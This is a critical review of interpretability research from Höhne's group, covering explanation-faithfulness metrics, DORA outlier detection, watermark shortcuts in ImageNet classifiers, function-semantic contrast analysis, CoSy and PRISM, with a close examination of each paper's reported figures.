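In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (2025), Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, again including Höhne, tried to replace the many separate tests with one. They proposed that an explanation should change in step with the model, so a distortion that hardly affects what the model does should hardly affect the explanation, and a larger distortion should affect it more. Robustness tests cover the small changes and weight randomisation covers the large ones,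 so a single criterion, which they call Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), could include both.

According to Höhne, earlier metrics often assume that a model responds linearly, or that a disturbance has the same effect everywhere. GEF corrects for this by using differential geometry to measure the changes. The main results are a common theoretical framework for metrics that had developed separately and a faster version, Fast-GEF. The framework applies to images, text and tables. But if the criterion compares only the size of the changes, it can't settle a disagreement like the one over the North Atlantic, because a heatmap with red and blue swapped changes by exactly as much as the original.

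*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) casts doubt on whether a single criterion is possible. It proves that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One criterion checks whether the features an explanation marks are enough to support the prediction, and another checks whether removing them weakens the prediction.

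An invented example shows how these two criteria can conflict without either being mistaken. A network's confidence in "castle" is 90% if a photograph contains a flag together with a tower or a wall, 60% if it contains a tower or a wall without a flag, and 0% otherwise. For a photograph with all three, one explanation marks the tower and another marks the flag. The tower is the better explanation by the first criterion, because the tower alone gives 60% and the flag alone gives 0%. The flag is better by the second, because removing it lowers the confidence to 60%, while removing the tower leaves it at 90% because the wall is still there.

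Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, which developers must complete by considering what the explanation is for. They also point out that testing a metric's reliability doesn't show that it specifies the right requirement, a limit that also applies to MetaQuantus. The Quantus paper had partly anticipated this view by saying that users must fit an evaluation to the application, data, model and intended audience. GEF is instead meant to make separate, task-specific evaluations unnecessary. The castle example favours the Quantus paper's position, at least where features can stand in for each other.

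This freedom of choice also creates a risk, because Höhne's group found that evaluation results can be manipulated. To address this, the group proposes the mean resilience rank, which measures whether the ranking of explanation methods holds across different settings of a metric. A ranking that holds is harder to dismiss as the product of one convenient setting, but the metric may still be wrong for the task.

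### Choosing a method for climate data

Bommer and colleagues give a practical example of choosing an explanation method. They trained two kinds of network on data from 40 runs of a climate model covering 1920 to 2080. They recommend first deciding which properties matter for the task, then scoring the methods on those properties before choosing one. For their own task, they wanted explanations that were stable, concise, faithful and responsive to changes in the network's weights.

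For the simpler of the two networks, all nine methods had a similar stability skill, between 0.85 and 0.93, so stability didn't help in choosing between them. LRP, integrated gradients and input times gradient were the most faithful, with skills of up to about 0.6. Methods that measure only how sensitive the output is to each point, such as SmoothGrad, were less faithful but did better on weight randomisation. No method was best on every property the authors wanted. They chose LRP and advised using a method like SmoothGrad alongside it, so a climate scientist would still have two different heatmaps to interpret.

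NoiseGrad had made explanations much more stable on images of digits in the group's earlier work, but it brought no significant gain in stability over the plain gradient method for this network. The authors attribute this to the large natural variation in climate data. The difference supports their advice to run a new evaluation for each task.

Their final interpretation goes further than the scores support. They conclude from the LRP heatmap that the network "heavily depends" on the North Atlantic. But in the localisation test, which measured how much of the highest relevance fell in that region, every method had low skill. The authors suggest that they may have chosen the size or position of the region badly. That is possible, but the relevance may also be more spread out than it looks to someone who expects to see the North Atlantic in the heatmap.

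### Whether a good score helps anyone

None of these metrics involves a person using an explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its usefulness, measured by how well people do a specific task with it, and warns against confusing the two. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) review 362 publications in *Unifying VXAI* and call studies with people the gold standard for testing whether explanations help. They add that a faithful explanation need not seem plausible to people, or the other way round. They also provide some of the support that the 2020 B-LRP paper lacked for its warning about blind belief. They cite van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who point out that people trust predictions more readily when an explanation comes with them, often without examining the explanation closely.

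The group has partly answered this in its papers. In the Quantus paper, Hedström and colleagues accept that evaluation by people is important but call people "questionable judges of quality". The red lamppost in the castle heatmap supports this view. The MetaQuantus paper adds that a faithful explanation may be too complex for its user to understand, which is one reason to measure complexity too.

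This answers the proposal that people should judge whether heatmaps are correct. It doesn't answer the objection about usefulness, because a study can measure whether a heatmap helps without asking anyone to judge it. For example, researchers could count how many tumours pathologists miss with and without one. Metrics would still be worthwhile before such a study, since they can screen many methods on thousands of images with little effort. But a method that passed the screening might not help the pathologists.

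## Looking for faults inside deep networks, 2023 to 2026

A heatmap can explain a prediction correctly while a fault elsewhere in the network goes unnoticed. Höhne told BIFOLD in 2021 that a "holistic understanding" was still missing. To get closer to it, her group has developed methods that examine what the units inside a network have learned, without starting from any one prediction.

Many ImageNet photographs carry Chinese watermarks, and networks trained on them tend to associate these with the class "carton". Suppose a developer makes heatmaps for 50 photographs of cartons without watermarks. All 50 heatmaps mark the carton, and all may be faithful, because the network had no watermark to use. The developer will notice the fault only by happening to make a heatmap for a photograph with a watermark and understanding what the highlighted patch means. Even then, the heatmap covers only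 one picture and one class, although the same watermark may also affect "broom" and "safe". Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, call this failure to find unknown faults the main limitation of local explanations.

One of the six work packages in Höhne's project was to extract meaningful concepts from a network's internal units. Höhne writes in her final report that the project later moved further towards evaluation and the inner workings of large models, as new methods and publications appeared.

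### DORA step by step

DORA, short for Data-Agnostic Representation Analysis, searches a layer of a network for units that respond unlike the others. Watermarks have nothing to do with recognising objects, so a unit that has learned to detect them should stand out. For ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet, the procedure was:

1. Choose a layer. The team took the 512 units just before the output, which developers often reuse for other tasks.
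2. For each unit, generate five artificial images by activation maximisation. Each image starts as random noise and goes through 500 small adjustments.
3. Run the images through the network and record how strongly all 512 units respond. Averaging over a unit's five images gives a list of 512 numbers for that unit.
4. Compare the lists. Units with similar lists probably respond to similar things.
5. Flag the roughly 1% of units that are most isolated from their nearest neighbours, and look at their images.

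The distance between two units is

distance = √((1 − cos θ) / 2)

where θ is the angle between their lists. In an invented layer with only two units, the first unit's images produce responses of 4 and 3, and the second unit's images produce 3 and 4. The cosine is 24/25, so the distance is 0.14 and the units respond to much the same things. If each unit ignored the other's images, the lists would be (4, 0) and (0, 4) and the distance would be 0.71.

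DORA needs the network's weights but not its training data. This helps when the available photographs don't contain what a unit has learned. One unit in CLIP, a model trained on undisclosed images and captions, responds to Star Wars. ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate this unit most are misleading. The unit's artificial image does reveal the Star Wars theme.

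The team tested the idea on a network that had learned 200 classes of photographs and ten handwritten digits, so the digit outputs should be the outliers. With the settings the team later used on real networks, a random digit output ranked as more unusual than a random photograph output 87% of the time. This was a fairly easy case, since white digits on a black background look nothing like photographs.

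On real networks, Bykov and colleagues found the following:

| Network | Units in the layer | Units flagged | Watermark detectors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 6 | 0 |

The paper gives the number of flagged units in ResNet18 as five but lists six. The watermark detector in ResNet18 had an AUC of 0.94 for telling watermarked photographs from clean ones. Its nearest neighbours also responded to watermarks, so the team found a group of such units from one flagged unit. In CLIP, the strongest outlier detected white backgrounds, and the others seemed to detect rare but natural things.

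Bykov and colleagues write that outliers "often" correspond to undesired concepts. In the three ImageNet networks, six of the 29 flagged units did, which is closer to "sometimes". Flagging is still useful because a person can look at the images for 29 units in an afternoon, while the three layers together have 2,816 units.

### Watermarks in ImageNet networks

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, measured how far the watermark problem extends. They added a random string of seven characters to each of 998 ImageNet photographs and compared how 20 popular networks responded to the photographs with and without the string. They tested Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and Arabic numerals separately.

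Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect. Nearly all the networks had outputs sensitive to them, and the classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". Some outputs fell rather than rose when a watermark was present. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive.

The count of 285 depends on the cutoff and also includes outputs that the watermark suppresses. In a later paper, the group counted only outputs with an AUC above 0.9 and found 21 in GoogLeNet. Both counts show that the problem goes well beyond cartons, but the larger one, more than a quarter of all classes, includes much weaker effects.

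Sensitivity to text isn't always a fault. The outputs that responded most to Latin characters included "web site" and "book jacket", and Bykov and colleagues accept that text is a natural clue for such classes. The DORA paper is less careful on this point. It treats a unit in DenseNet121 that detects Latin text as an artefact because ImageNet has no class for watermarks, although detecting text can help a network recognise book jackets. DORA flagged this unit only after the team raised the share of outliers from 1% to 3.5%.

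The same unit is more worrying in a medical network, because X-ray images can contain printed markers that reveal the hospital, and a network could use these as a shortcut to a diagnosis. When the team retrained all of DenseNet121's weights on chest X-rays, the unit's AUC for Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. The text detector therefore survived retraining, but the experiment doesn't show that the X-ray network used it for any diagnosis.

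### Outputs that act alike but mean different things

Bykov, Kopf and Höhne (2023), in *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis*, instead looked for outputs that respond to similar pictures even though the things they represent don't look alike. The outputs for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute" should respond to similar pictures, because the dogs look alike. If the outputs for "safe" and "apron" also respond to the same pictures, something other than the objects' appearance must connect them.

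The method compares every pair of outputs in two ways. The first is the distance between their responses, measured much as in DORA but with real photographs. The second is the distance between the class names in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Because the two distances have different scales, the method converts each to a percentile among all pairs:

contrast = percentile of the distance in meaning − percentile of the distance in response

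A high score means that two outputs respond similarly even though their classes are far apart in meaning. A person then looks at the photographs that activate both outputs and tries to find the reason.

In DenseNet-161, this led the team to a fault it had not known about. The outputs for "diaper" and "rocking chair" responded alike because many training photographs of rocking chairs had children in them. When the team pasted a child onto a picture of a chair, the network's prediction shifted towards "rocking chair". The network also confidently labelled a photograph of a fisherman as a kind of fish, although there was no fish in the picture.

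The team examined the 1,000 highest-contrast pairs among those that responded most alike. It attributed 32% to objects that often appear together, 12.3% to shared backgrounds and 2.6% to unnatural factors such as watermarks. Most of the remaining pairs looked alike, such as "geyser" and "steam locomotive", which both involve clouds of vapour.

The team tested the method on pairs of outputs already known to be sensitive to watermarks. GoogLeNet has 21 such outputs, which form 210 pairs, and DenseNet-161 has 22, which form 231. Each network has 499,500 pairs in total. The method's 10,000 highest-ranked pairs included 52 of the known pairs in GoogLeNet and 42 in DenseNet-161, while random selection would have found four or five in each network. But the method missed at least three quarters of the known pairs, and nobody can realistically inspect 10,000 pairs by hand. The top 1,000 included eight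 known pairs in GoogLeNet and none in DenseNet-161.

The contrast score may also add less than the method's name suggests. Before ranking the pairs, the team kept only the 2.5% of them that responded most alike, or about 12,500. The top 10,000 are therefore four fifths of those that remained, so most of the improvement over chance must come from this filter.

### Using a finding

A developer who suspects a watermark can insert it into ordinary test photographs, as researchers did with the horse watermark, and count how many answers change. An earlier study that Bykov and colleagues cite reported that transparent Chinese watermarks reduced the performance of ImageNet networks by 10.6% on average. The developer can also go back to the training data, as the group did with the rocking chairs, and add pictures that break the connection.

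If retraining the whole network is impractical, leaving out the affected units may be enough. Bykov and colleagues kept DenseNet-161 fixed and trained only a new final layer on Caltech-256, another photo collection. Leaving out the 0.5% of units most sensitive to watermarks significantly reduced the new outputs' sensitivity to them, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. The developer has to know what the fault is in order to rank the units by their response to it. The experiment measured how sensitive the outputs were to watermarks, but not how many mistakes watermarks caused before and after the units were left out.

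An auditor could use the same searches to decide what to test. DORA would suit an auditor without access to the training data, but it requires access to the network's internals, which a company that offers its model only as an online service may not grant. Höhne's claim about auditing safety-critical systems concerns function-semantic contrast analysis in particular. Her example is a network that recognises "monitor" by watermarks instead of by the object. The rocking chairs show that the method can produce such leads. However, a recovery rate of 18% to 25% is low for an audit that has to find most of the faults, and the published tests used photo classifiers, not a safety-critical system.

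### CoSy: testing descriptions of units

All these searches end with a person looking at pictures and deciding what a unit responds to. Because networks have thousands of units, researchers have automated this step with methods that produce neuron descriptions, short texts describing what each unit responds to. Höhne's group presented one such method, INVERT, in 2023. A wrong description could lead a developer to look for the wrong fault, and until recently each method had its own measure of success.

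Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, which Höhne co-wrote, proposed a common test:

1. Give the description to an image generator and have it produce pictures of the concept, for example 50 pictures of a submarine.
2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the unit's responses.
3. Calculate how often the unit responds more strongly to a generated picture than to a control photograph (the AUC), and how far apart the average responses are.

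As with MetaQuantus, the researchers also checked the evaluation method itself. They used output units, whose correct description is known because it is the name of the class. In four networks, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen names.

They then compared three description methods on 50 random units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. The average AUCs were:

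| Network (training data) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has the highest AUC in four of the six networks and ties in a fifth, but it chooses its descriptions by maximising AUC, which Kopf and colleagues acknowledge may favour it. CLIP-Dissect scores highest in five of the six on the other measure, the difference between average responses. The safer conclusion is that both are much better than MILAN, at least for descriptions that an image generator can draw. MILAN often produces phrases such as "white areas" or "nothing", and its scores may be low partly because the generator has trouble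 drawing them. That limitation could matter for finding faults, since "white background" was the right description of DORA's strongest outlier in CLIP.

All the methods did worse in the lower layers of ResNet18, where units tend to detect simple patterns that are hard to put into words. CoSy has become a reference point for later work such as *LINE* (2026), which presents a newer description method for vision models and uses CoSy as a benchmark.

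A high CoSy score means that the description names something the unit responds to, but the unit may also respond to other things. In the CoSy paper's check, the class names of 50 GoogLeNet outputs scored 0.99 on average. If 285 of the network's 1,000 outputs are sensitive to watermarks, about 14 of those 50 would be too. "Carton" is a good description of the carton output by this test, but a developer who relied on it would miss that the output also responds to watermarks.

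### PRISM: several meanings for one unit

PRISM allows a unit in a language model to have more than one description. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), again including Höhne, present the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's responses and sort them by similarity into five groups. A large language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then describes what the excerpts in each group have in common. Researchers at OpenAI had labelled one unit in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

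The paper scored the descriptions with a version of CoSy adapted to text, which uses generated sentences instead of generated pictures. It tested ordinary units in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, and features from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma Scope. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks meant to split a model's activity into parts with one meaning each. The rival method was GPT-Explain for GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric for the others, both of which give one description per unit.

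| Model | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The PRISM paper bases its claim of more accurate descriptions mainly on the first column. This comparison favours PRISM, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if all of them are guesses. The paper's control experiment shows how large this advantage is. When GPT-2 XL's units were given descriptions from other units, the best of five still reached 0.65, slightly above GPT-Explain's 0.64 with real descriptions.

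PRISM's 0.85 is clearly better than 0.65, so for GPT-2 XL at least one of the five descriptions usually captures something real. The average score of the five descriptions only matches the rival's score for GPT-2 XL and is worse for the other three models. If a unit had five meanings and PRISM had found them all, the average should be high too. A user reading all five descriptions can't tell from the text which one to believe, although the individual scores would help.

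In a small check against human judgement, one co-author described the text groups for six units without seeing PRISM's answers and rated how varied each unit's meanings were. Kopf and colleagues report that these ratings correlated highly with PRISM's own measure of variety, and they call for more rigorous studies with people.

### How far the evidence reaches

Most of this work concerns image classifiers, and much of it concerns one fault, the Chinese watermark. A watermark is easy to study because a researcher can paste it onto any photograph and measure the response. Faults such as bias against one group of patients have no such simple trigger. The language models in the PRISM study are small by current standards, and the study describes what units respond to without looking for faults.

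A suspicious unit may have little influence on the network's output, because later layers can give it little weight. The evidence is better where the researchers checked the effect on the output. When they ran the artificial images from ResNet18's watermark detectors through the whole network, it mostly classified them as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". The pasted child is even stronger evidence, because only one thing in the picture changed. A comparable test of the X-ray network's text detector would add and remove printed letters and count how many diagnoses changed.

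The searches can also miss faults. DORA relies on faulty units being rare, and Bykov and colleagues warn that it may fail when a fault affects many units, because those units no longer stand out. Units with several meanings are also a problem, because DORA averages their responses into one list. Höhne adds in her final report that people can manipulate many common global explanations, including pictures of what a unit responds to.

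An auditor who finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the network is sound. To estimate how often the search finds real faults, the auditor could train a copy of the network with a planted fault and check whether the search detects it, much as the DORA team did with the handwritten digits. A high detection rate would make a clean result more informative, but only for faults that resemble the planted one.
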